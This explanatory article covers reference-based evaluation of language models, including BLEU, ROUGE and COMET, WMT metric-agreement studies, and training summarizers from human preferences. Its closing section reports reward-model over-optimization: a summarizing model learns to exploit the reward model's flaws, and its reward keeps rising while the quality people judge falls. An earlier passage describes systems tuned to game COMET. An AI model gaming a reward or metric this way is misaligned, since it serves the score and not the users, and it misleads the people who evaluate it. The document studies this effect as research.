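# Judging Language Models by Reference Answers and by Realistic Use

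## What reference answers are and how models are trained and scored with them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers have relied heavily on reference answers, both to teach models which outputs are good and to check whether the teaching worked. A reference answer is an output that somebody fixes in advance, such as a human translation, the key to an exam or a set of tests for a piece of software. Developers train the model to reproduce it, or score the model's output against it. Researchers have long disputed how far an output's closeness to the reference answer reflects its usefulness to the person who asked. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathers around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, mainly about the limits of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models.

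How well a reference answer separates good outputs from bad ones depends on the request. If a user asks for a 15 percent tip on an 80-dollar bill, the reference "12 dollars" separates right outputs from wrong ones about as well as any human judge could. Suppose instead that the user wants a short note asking a neighbour to turn the music down, and the reference is "Hi Sam, could you turn the music down after ten? Thanks!" A model might write, "Sorry to bother you, but the bass is coming through our wall. Would you mind lowering it at night?" Most people would happily send either note. But the model's note contains only two of the reference's eleven words, "you" and "the", so a grader that counts shared words scores it two out of eleven. The same grader gives ten out of eleven to a copy of the reference with "down" changed to "up", even though that note asks for the opposite of what the user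 wants.

Requests like the note seem to be more common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 70 percent (26,070) were open-ended, meaning they allow several valid responses, and about 24 percent (8,817) were closed-ended. The sample leaves out long requests and conversations of more than one turn, so the split is rough.

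### The reference as a training target

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on requests paired with example outputs, which serve as the reference answers. The model learns to imitate each example by predicting it word by word.

Call the request x and the words of the reference y₁ to y_T. At each step the model receives the request and the reference words so far, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, adds up minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each reference word:

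L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In practice models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same. If the model gives "Hi" a probability of 0.4 as the first word of the note to Sam, that word adds 0.92 to the loss, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time to lower the total loss, which makes the reference more probable.

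The formula uses only the probability of the reference word. If "Hi" gets 0.4, it adds the same 0.92 whether the remaining 0.6 goes to "Hello" or to an insult. A single example therefore doesn't show which departures from it are harmless. But over thousands of notes by different writers, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often those writers chose each word, so the model can learn that "Hello" is a normal opening too. The model learns how the writers of the references write, and the value of that depends on how well they write.

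### The reference as a standard for scoring

During evaluation, the model answers without seeing the reference answer, and a grader then compares the two. A reference-based metric automatically scores how closely an output matches one or more reference answers. The simplest metric, exact matching, gives full marks to an answer identical to the reference and zero to any other. Text-overlap metrics give partial credit by counting the words or sequences of words that the output and reference share. The best known are BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries.

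Learned similarity compares meaning instead of wording. A trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the metric measures the distance between the lists. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how all these methods have performed. Overlap scores are quick and easy to compute but give paraphrases lower scores. Learned similarity handles paraphrases better and generally agrees better with human ratings, but it can rate a sentence and its negation as similar.

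Graders usually check software by running it. The reference is a set of tests, often hidden from the model, and any program that returns the expected results passes, however it is written.

Every grader makes two kinds of errors. A false negative is a good output that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a bad output that it accepts. Exact matching against "12" rejects "twelve" and "The tip is $12", which are both false negatives. A programmer might loosen the rule to accept any output that contains the characters "12". The new rule accepts "The tip is $12", but it also accepts "$120", which is a false positive. A change that removes errors of one kind often adds some of the other, and a person has to read a sample of the outputs to find out how many.

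### Judging without a fixed answer

Graders can also score outputs by preference rather than by closeness to a reference answer. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which raters prefer its output. One of the two outputs may be a reference answer, such as a human expert's work, but the rater still judges which is better, not how similar they are.

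Preferences can also be used in training. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Preference training then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, or with human raters directly. There is no target text to copy, so the note about the bass coming through the wall can earn a high score for its own quality.

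Human raters are slow and expensive, so many evaluations replace them with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Only some judges are given a reference answer. In the studies that Oliva and colleagues collect, model judges agree with people better than the older metrics do, but agreement is still low to moderate and varies a good deal. A judge's scores shift with the wording of its instructions, and judges tend to give higher scores to long and polished outputs, including some with factual errors.

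A rubric gives a human or model grader more definite guidance by listing weighted criteria for a particular task, each graded separately. A rubric for the note to Sam might award three points for making the request clear and two for a friendly tone, and subtract four for a threat. The note can be worded in any way that meets the criteria, but the rubric's author still decides in advance what counts as good.

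### Real use and construct validity

A grader can be accurate on every item of a test even when the items have little to do with what people want from a model. The use distribution is the mix of requests that people send, with their real frequencies and wording. OpenAI publishes partial data on it for ChatGPT, based on the automatic classification of a million messages a month from adults. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from the company's files that in September 2026 practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring and questions about health and fitness, made up 28.1 percent of messages, and writing 21.4 percent. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up 4.6 percent. In July 2024 writing had made up 34.1 percent and the technical group 13.5 percent, so a test set that copied that month's mix would now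 heavily overrepresent both.

These figures describe one group of users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, the firm's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical work. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the United States, groups conversations by subject instead. Health and medicine is the largest group, with one conversation in ten. A developer who wants a test to resemble real use has to decide which users it should represent and how to categorize their use.

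Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by dividing a benchmark into the quality of interest, the task that stands in for it and the scoring rule. For GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the quality of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the rule is exact matching. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about treating its scores as evidence about logical reasoning more broadly.

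One can check construct validity by comparing how benchmarks rank models. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and more similarly than a benchmark of reasoning and a benchmark of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they divided the formats into model judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer helped predict similar rankings.

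Single benchmarks can mislead in the same way. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. Their analysis does not separate out general ability, which raises a model's scores on many tests at once and could explain part of the pattern among the capability tests.

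### Why references became standard

The case for references is mostly practical. Once someone has paid for the answers, a computer can score any number of outputs cheaply, whereas human raters must be paid every time. Oliva and colleagues give cost and limited scale as the reasons researchers turned to automatic metrics, even though human evaluation remained the accepted standard. A fixed answer key and scoring rule also give the same output the same score every time, and they let researchers compare systems from different laboratories on one scale.

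That comparability has had large effects. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how the most advanced AI failed to beat plain statistical methods on a 1987 speech recognition test, which contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification contest, and set off the rise of deep learning.

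References are still the usual way to score a model, at least in published research. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Nearly all of the 445 were recent, and none was later than 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark worked. Many benchmarks combine several scoring methods, so the shares in the middle column add up to more than 100 percent.

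| Scoring method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Matching with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Tasks were often chosen for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 42.6 percent reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3 percent took all their items from easily available datasets. Only 17.1 percent drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5 percent used only artificial ones. About half (53.4 percent) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

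Some of these categories require judgement, and when a second expert recoded 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out tests that companies release without a conference paper. It stops in 2024, so it may understate how often developers now use model judges.

### Three gaps between a score and usefulness

A model can score well against reference answers and still not be useful. The references or the method of comparing answers with them may be poor, or the test may use the wrong tasks. The cause matters because better reference answers won't improve a test whose tasks nobody needs.

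A poor reference answer, one that is wrong or mediocre, lowers the evaluation score of any model that does better than the person who wrote it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the reference's flaw, and more examples from the same source reinforce it. The choice of reference can also affect evaluations of the metrics themselves. Oliva and colleagues cite Moramarco and colleagues (2022), who compared several automatic metrics on medical notes and got different results depending on which text served as the reference.

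In the note to Sam, the reference was fine, and the problem was scoring by counting shared words. A poor method of comparing answers with references can also change how models rank. Desai and colleagues checked their results against those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation that had used some of the same benchmarks. On ten benchmarks the two sets of rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, which use exact matching on freely written answers, the correlation was only 0.25. Formatting is probably the cause. HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question, and Desai and colleagues had not, so a model could know the answer but lose the point because of how it formatted it. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both evaluations.

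Wrong tasks are harder to notice, because the scores can still be accurate. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how a model handles large numbers. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object on similar grounds to presenting tests such as ImageNet and GLUE (a collection of language tasks) as measures of general ability. They argue that any such test is finite and specific, and cannot represent everything that "general" implies. They do not dispute that the tests are useful for narrower purposes.

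In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) propose measuring how a system changes what its users can do. They define utility as the difference between what a person can do after using a system and what the same person could do before, or could do without it. Scoring outputs alone cannot measure that difference. Their 28 cases include teaching tools that help students complete the task in front of them but often leave them no better at remembering the material or applying it elsewhere. A student's finished exercise could match the answer key on every line even if the student had made no such progress. Because the cases are a collection of documented failures, they cannot show how common such failures are.

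## Machine translation: scoring by overlap with a human translation

For decades, researchers have tested translation programs by comparing their output with a translation that a person wrote. Most sentences have many good translations, so this comparison has the same weakness as the word count for the note to Sam. The field has unusually good evidence on how much this matters, because professional annotators at an annual competition, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), rate the same outputs that the automatic metrics score.

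### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. It counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, such as the 2-gram "the patient". For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the count, so an n-gram is counted as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference containing "the".

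BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions up to some length N and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 when the output's word count c is at least the reference's word count r, and exp(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter. Without it, precision would reward a program for translating only the words it was most likely to get right.

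Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take this medicine" and N is 2. Two programs translate the sentence differently:

| | "The patient should take this medicine" | "Do not give the patient this drug" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching 2-grams | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 7/6) = 0.85 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.85 × √(1 × 0.8) = 0.76 | √(0.571 × 0.167) = 0.31 |

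The dangerous translation scores much higher. It omits "not", which loses it one 2-gram match and adds a small brevity penalty. Omitting "this" instead would give the same score, because BLEU doesn't account for which words matter. BLEU also gives little weight to word order, so "Take this medicine the patient should not" scores 0.91.

BLEU can use several references and gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them. But adding "Do not give this medicine to the patient" as a second reference raises the safe translation's score only to 0.65, which is still below 0.76.

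Developers normally set N to 4, which gives both translations a score of zero because neither shares a run of four words with the original reference. They also add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the score, so a single sentence has little effect. The usual defense of BLEU is therefore that its scores for individual sentences may be wrong, but if they are about equally wrong for every program, it can still rank the programs correctly.

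### When BLEU and human judges disagree

The defense fails when one program is wrongly marked down more often than its rivals. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes such cases. In a 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had edited its machine output, which made it read better without bringing its wording closer to the references. In a second comparison, judges preferred Systran, a program built on handwritten rules, to statistical programs with higher BLEU scores. The researchers still considered BLEU suitable for tracking small changes to one program or comparing programs of similar design.

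Translators tend to carry the word order and phrasing of the source into their reference translations, a style researchers call translationese. A program that translates just as literally will match these references more often than one that writes natural prose. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had linguists paraphrase the English-to-German references from WMT 2019. For every metric they tried, scores against the paraphrases agreed better with human ratings. Adding more ordinary references did not improve BLEU's agreement with human ratings on high-quality output.

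In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag and other colleagues tuned one English-to-German system against standard references and another against the paraphrased ones. Human raters found the second significantly better, yet it scored 5 BLEU points lower on the standard references. A team that relied on those references would have chosen the worse system, and the margin would have looked decisive. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues estimate that a lead of 3 BLEU points normally gives 80 percent confidence that annotators will also see a significant difference.

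### COMET and other learned metrics

A model can learn to compare translations from examples of human judgement, which is less crude than counting words. COMET, the most widely used metric of this kind, takes three texts: the source, the output and the reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers start with a language model already trained on text in many languages, add a component that produces a single number, and train the whole on ratings from past WMT competitions. Most of these ratings are scores from 0 to 100 that people gave to individual segments. COMET can therefore learn to leave the score unchanged when a translation uses "drug" for "medicine" and to lower it a lot when a "not" is missing, provided the ratings contain enough such cases. In studies from 2021 to 2023, trained metrics matched human judgements much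 more closely than overlap metrics did.

A learned metric is least reliable on outputs unlike those in its training data. Zouhar and colleagues used COMET to score a commercial system's translations from English into Ukrainian, which averaged 0.832. When they substituted the same system's Russian translations, which are useless to someone who needs Ukrainian, the average fell only to 0.807. Fluent Ukrainian sentences unrelated to the source averaged 0.472, and blank lines, which BLEU would have scored zero, averaged 0.329.

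COMET scores are also hard to compare across papers. One set of English-to-Chinese translations scored 0.911 with an old version of the COMET software and 0.862 with a newer version running the same model. Scores also depend on the ratings used to train the metric. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the best-rated quarter of the English-to-Chinese examples and retrained the metric, its average score for an unchanged set of translations fell from 0.770 to 0.751. So a language pair can score badly partly because earlier programs translated it badly. Zouhar and colleagues recommend reporting the software version, scoring blank and wrong-language outputs as zero, and running an overlap metric alongside COMET.

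### Agreement with annotators at WMT in 2025

WMT's annotators score translations using one of two procedures, MQM or ESA, and mark errors first in both. In MQM, they classify each error and label it minor or major, and the score generally falls by one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In ESA, they rate the whole translation from 0 to 100 after marking the errors. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic graders with these annotations. Of the fourteen language pairs that had reference translations, annotators rated twelve with ESA and two with MQM.

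The table gives average agreement on those fourteen pairs, where 1 is perfect. The system column shows whether a grader and the annotators separate the same translation systems with similar confidence. The segment column shows how often they rank translations of the same passage in the same order. chrF is similar to BLEU but counts runs of characters, COMETKiwi is a version of COMET that works without references, and TASER is a set of instructions for OpenAI's o3 model.

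| Grader | Sees a reference | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

General-purpose language models are now the best at identifying the better of two translation systems, even without a reference. On single passages, the old overlap metrics did better than these models, though no method did well. Sentinel-cand is a grader deliberately given only the output, without the source or a reference, so it cannot check accuracy. It still matched the annotators' order slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did. The two TASER rows give the clearest evidence on references because they differ only in whether the method used one. A reference helped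 little when comparing systems and a good deal more on single passages.

BLEU's lead over COMET reverses the pattern of recent years, and Lavie and colleagues do not fully explain it. The 2025 passages were fewer, longer and harder than before, and they covered more languages. But BLEU led partly because developers had been using COMET to build their systems. When the comparison included only general-purpose models and public translation services, which are unlikely to have been tuned on a metric, COMET's agreement on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed, so the two were level.

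*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the translation contest's automatic rankings might favor systems that use metrics to choose among several candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in those rankings for all but one language pair. In the human ratings, however, it did considerably worse than the top-rated systems, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

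Poor references hurt the overlap metrics most. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs where annotators rated the human reference above every system with three where they ranked it in the middle. In the second group, BLEU's agreement with annotators on systems was 0.15 lower and COMET's was 0.04 lower, while several graders that don't use a reference did better. The eight language pairs differ in many other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is as expected.

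### The case for dropping references

Mediocre references have become common. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked up how annotators had rated the human references in WMT's MQM evaluations, which rank the references alongside the systems' translations. A reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when the two available English to German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the reference segments, depending on the language pair and year.

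References cause trouble in grammar correction too, where the standard metrics compare a program's edits with a fixed list of a human editor's. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, tested two of these metrics on pairs of corrections that people had compared. The metrics picked the preferred correction 50 and 47 percent of the time, which is about chance. A small reward model that used no references picked it 84 percent of the time. The researchers also used this reward model to steer a program as it wrote its corrections, and GPT-5 preferred the steered version to the original in 64 percent of comparisons.

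### Why dropping them is not a cure

Critics of reference-free metrics worry about using one model both to guide the writing and to grade it. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that a reference-free metric is effectively a translation model. A translation model scores every possible output y for a source x and searches for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also scores y given x, and the output that maximizes M is, by the metric's standard, the best possible translation. A metric that uses a reference r computes M(x, y, r), and a program being tested can't search for the maximum because it doesn't have r.

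One metric, Prism-src, scores an output by the average log-probability that a particular translation model assigns to it, so anyone can get a top score by running that model. Deutsch and colleagues ran it on a German sentence saying that a man isn't ill, he just has a "mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. "Kater" also means a tomcat, and the model wrote that "he has only one powerful cat." This translation scored −0.4 and the correct human translation scored −1.6, where higher is better.

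Researchers generated several candidate translations with a translation program and kept the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET. For German to English, the chosen translations scored 0.478, against 0.347 for the best competitor at WMT 2019. But they were often average or worse when measured with BLEURT, a learned metric that does use references. This evidence is limited because BLEURT is also an automatic metric and no person rated the chosen translations.

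Deutsch and colleagues also took the translations that Prism-src rates highest and used them as references for an ordinary similarity metric. The scores closely tracked Prism-src's own. On this evidence, a reference-free metric works much like a comparison with a hidden, machine-written reference. Systems that resemble the metric's model will score well, and a better translation can lose points for differing from that reference. They recommend using such metrics to diagnose what a model does, and advise against using them to measure progress.

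Their evidence that these metrics penalize better text is weaker now. In the 2019 data, nearly every German-to-English system beat the human reference on Prism-src. They interpreted this as a bias against human writing because the human translations were very likely better. That assumption no longer holds in general. In 2025, the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, so a system that outscores it may have translated better.

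The argument about optimization has held up better, although COMET's fall in 2025 shows that developers can optimize for a metric even when it uses references, as the version of COMET in that comparison does. A program cannot see the references in the test, but its developers can train it on other texts until it produces translations that tend to score highly on COMET. Overlap metrics were largely unaffected, probably because few developers still tune their systems on them.

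WMT has moved toward references that machines help to write. For 2026, references come from people correcting machine output or from machine translations that another program selects (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes references built the second way. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, reference-free metrics scored the candidates, and a program kept the one that scored best for each document. In the first version, 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of the 198 that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had ranked fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, much as COMET had accepted Russian for Ukrainian.

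A penalty based on a language detector removed all the wrong-language choices, but ranking the remaining candidates was still difficult. On the 2025 data, the three metrics ranked pairs of translations in the same order as annotators only 56 to 58 percent of the time. When annotators rated the finished references, those from the strongest commercial models scored as well as the best competing systems. References the program had chosen from other models scored as much as 17 points lower than those systems on ESA's 100-point scale, and this error carries over into every metric that relies on them.

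Language models are also replacing the older metrics in the competition, both for choosing translations and for grading them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generate many candidates for each passage and have language models vote on pairs of them until one wins. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, entered a grader that uses GPT-4.1 mini to list a translation's errors without a reference. Two language pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, included both a machine translation corrected by a person and a translation written by a person from scratch. In both pairs, the grader ranked the corrected translation first and the one written from scratch fifteenth. The corrected translations may really be more polished, or the grader may penalize the freer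 choices people make when translating from scratch. Kim, Park and Kim could not distinguish between these explanations without human ratings.

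## Summarization: when readers prefer the model to the reference

A text has even more good summaries than good translations, because writers can choose different facts as well as different words. Researchers also used summarization for an early large-scale comparison between training a model to imitate reference summaries and training it on people's choices between summaries.

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, the standard reference-based metric for summaries, in *ROUGE* (2004). It is a family of scores that count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones. In its basic form, ROUGE divides the number of matches by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference the output covers, whereas BLEU divides by the number in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts 2-grams. ROUGE-L finds the longest series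 of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

Suppose the reference is "My landlord refused to repair the fridge." One model writes "declined" instead of "refused", which keeps the meaning, and another writes "agreed", which makes the summary false. Both summaries share six of the reference's seven words and four of its six 2-grams, so both score 0.86 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 0.67 on ROUGE-2.

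### Three weaknesses of imitation

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI give three reasons why supervised fine-tuning on human summaries can fail to produce the summaries readers want.

The loss penalizes serious and trivial errors equally, because it depends only on the probability the model gives the reference word. If the reference word is "refused" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss for that word is 1.61, whether the model's most probable word is "declined" or "agreed". With enough examples, a model may learn that "agreed" is rare in such summaries, but the loss doesn't reward learning this any more than learning which of two synonyms people use more often.

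The loss also rewards a model for making every reference more probable, including the bad ones. Stiennon and colleagues removed very short summaries from their training data partly because they found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor.

Finally, errors can build up. During training, the model predicts each word from the reference's earlier words. When it writes a summary, it predicts from its own earlier words, which may be unlike anything in the references. If it wrongly writes "My landlord agreed to repair the fridge", it may continue with "and I want to thank him", which fits the mistake but makes the summary worse. Developers can reduce such problems by searching for outputs with a high overall probability, but the search can make the text repetitive.

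### Training on people's choices

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They first trained models to imitate these summaries, then improved the models in three steps, which they repeated as they gathered more data.

The researchers first paid labelers to read a post and two summaries of it, and to choose the summary that would better inform somebody who could not see the post. The summaries came from the post's author, the imitation model and later versions of the model. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguous wording. In an earlier project, labelers had favored summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this time the researchers trained the labelers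 and monitored their work closely. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement among the researchers themselves. The published data contain 64,832 comparisons.

Next they trained a reward model. It starts as a copy of the imitation model, with an added component that produces a single score r(x, y) for a summary y of a post x. If a labeler preferred summary y₁ to summary y₂, the loss is:

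loss = − log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into the predicted probability that a labeler prefers y₁. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring summary and 1.31 otherwise. After training on many comparisons, a false word lowers a summary's score a lot if labelers regularly reject summaries for false words, and a change of synonym has little effect if they don't care about it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves most of the words unchanged, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time.

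In the last step they trained the summarizing model by reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, receives a reward for it, and adjusts its internal numbers so that summaries with high rewards become more likely. The reward is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the summary, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original imitation model gives it. The second term penalizes drift from the imitation model. With β at 0.05, the value used for the main results, a summary loses 0.5 points if the model in training is 22,000 times more likely to write it than the imitation model is. The average of the logarithm over summaries written by the model in training is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models differ. It reached 14 for the larger of the two final models, which makes the average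 penalty 0.7.

The penalty encourages the model to keep some variety in its writing. It also keeps the summaries similar to those in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

### Results on Reddit posts and news articles

Labelers compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries, which the posters had written themselves. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on human feedback, won 61 percent of its comparisons. An imitation model ten times larger won 43 percent. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries within the length limit, and the feedback models had learned to write them. A statistical adjustment for length lowered these models' win rates by about 5 points, but the larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still beat the references about 65 percent of the time. Labelers gave its summaries a perfect score of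 7 for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the references and 20 percent for an imitation model of the same size.

These results don't show that comparisons are better training data than examples of the same quality and cost. The labelers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, while the imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. A fair test would have been to pay the same labelers to write excellent summaries and train a model to imitate them, but Stiennon and colleagues considered that too expensive. The labelers who judged the results and those whose choices trained the reward model also worked for the same researchers, and other readers might want something different from a summary.

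News articles gave clearer evidence that references can be poor. The CNN/DailyMail dataset, long a standard in the field, pairs articles from the two outlets with the bullet-point highlights that appeared beside them. Labelers rated several kinds of summary from 1 to 7:

| Summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
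| T5, a model trained on the highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference (the highlights) | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7-billion imitation model trained on the highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion feedback model trained only on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |

Labelers rated an article's first three sentences higher than the reference summary. Length explains much of the gap, but Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the opening sentences would still score 5.68 at the reference's length. Of 143 cases, they read the 20 in which labelers had preferred the opening by three points or more. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because it was written for people who had already seen the headline. In 10, the reference included information not in the article.

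One article was about a Dutch technology company that had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference said what the robots were made of and who had created them, but left out the company and the event, and it scored 3. The imitation model's summary also left out both and scored 4. The article's opening sentences scored 7.

The T5 result complicates the claim that models imitate poor examples, because T5 learned from these highlights and still outscored them. It seems to have imitated them only loosely. By the researchers' measure, T5 copied about 69 percent of its text directly from the article, compared with 37 percent for the references. Copying from a news article is a fairly safe way to include its main facts and avoid adding false ones.

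### What happens when a model pursues a score too hard

Choosing summaries by ROUGE score, and so by closeness to the reference, improves them only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues had the smaller imitation model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post, then picked the one with the highest ROUGE score and, separately, the one their reward models scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, people's preference for the ROUGE choices peaked earlier and at a much lower level than their preference for the reward models' choices.

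ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. When labelers compared two summaries from an imitation model, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred about 57 percent of the time. For two summaries from the larger feedback model, that fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance, while the larger reward model's scores matched the labelers' preferences 62 percent of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time on these pairs, which limits how well any metric could predict their preferences.

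A reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for readers, and a summarizing model can learn to exploit its mistakes, which is called over-optimization. The researchers trained a series of models against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, while the reward model's scores kept rising. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the model with the weakest penalty wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by complaints, question marks and swearing. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used many of the same phrases, though all three summaries still gave the rough gist of the post.

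The final reward model had a milder fault, which was to undervalue edits that improved a summary by shortening it. The larger version scored the edited summary higher 63 percent of the time, while other people preferred it 76 percent of the time. Training a model to maximize this score will tend to make its summaries too long.

Human ratings are too expensive to map over-optimization in detail, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The paper trained a second reward model on the gold model's choices, then optimized language models against the second model while tracking both scores. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gap between the two scores grew by about as much as it did for smaller ones. Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model did not measurably improve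 the gold score reached at a given divergence, so the penalty's main benefit may be to keep training from going too far.

The gold scores followed a curve that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, so the entire gain is lost at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

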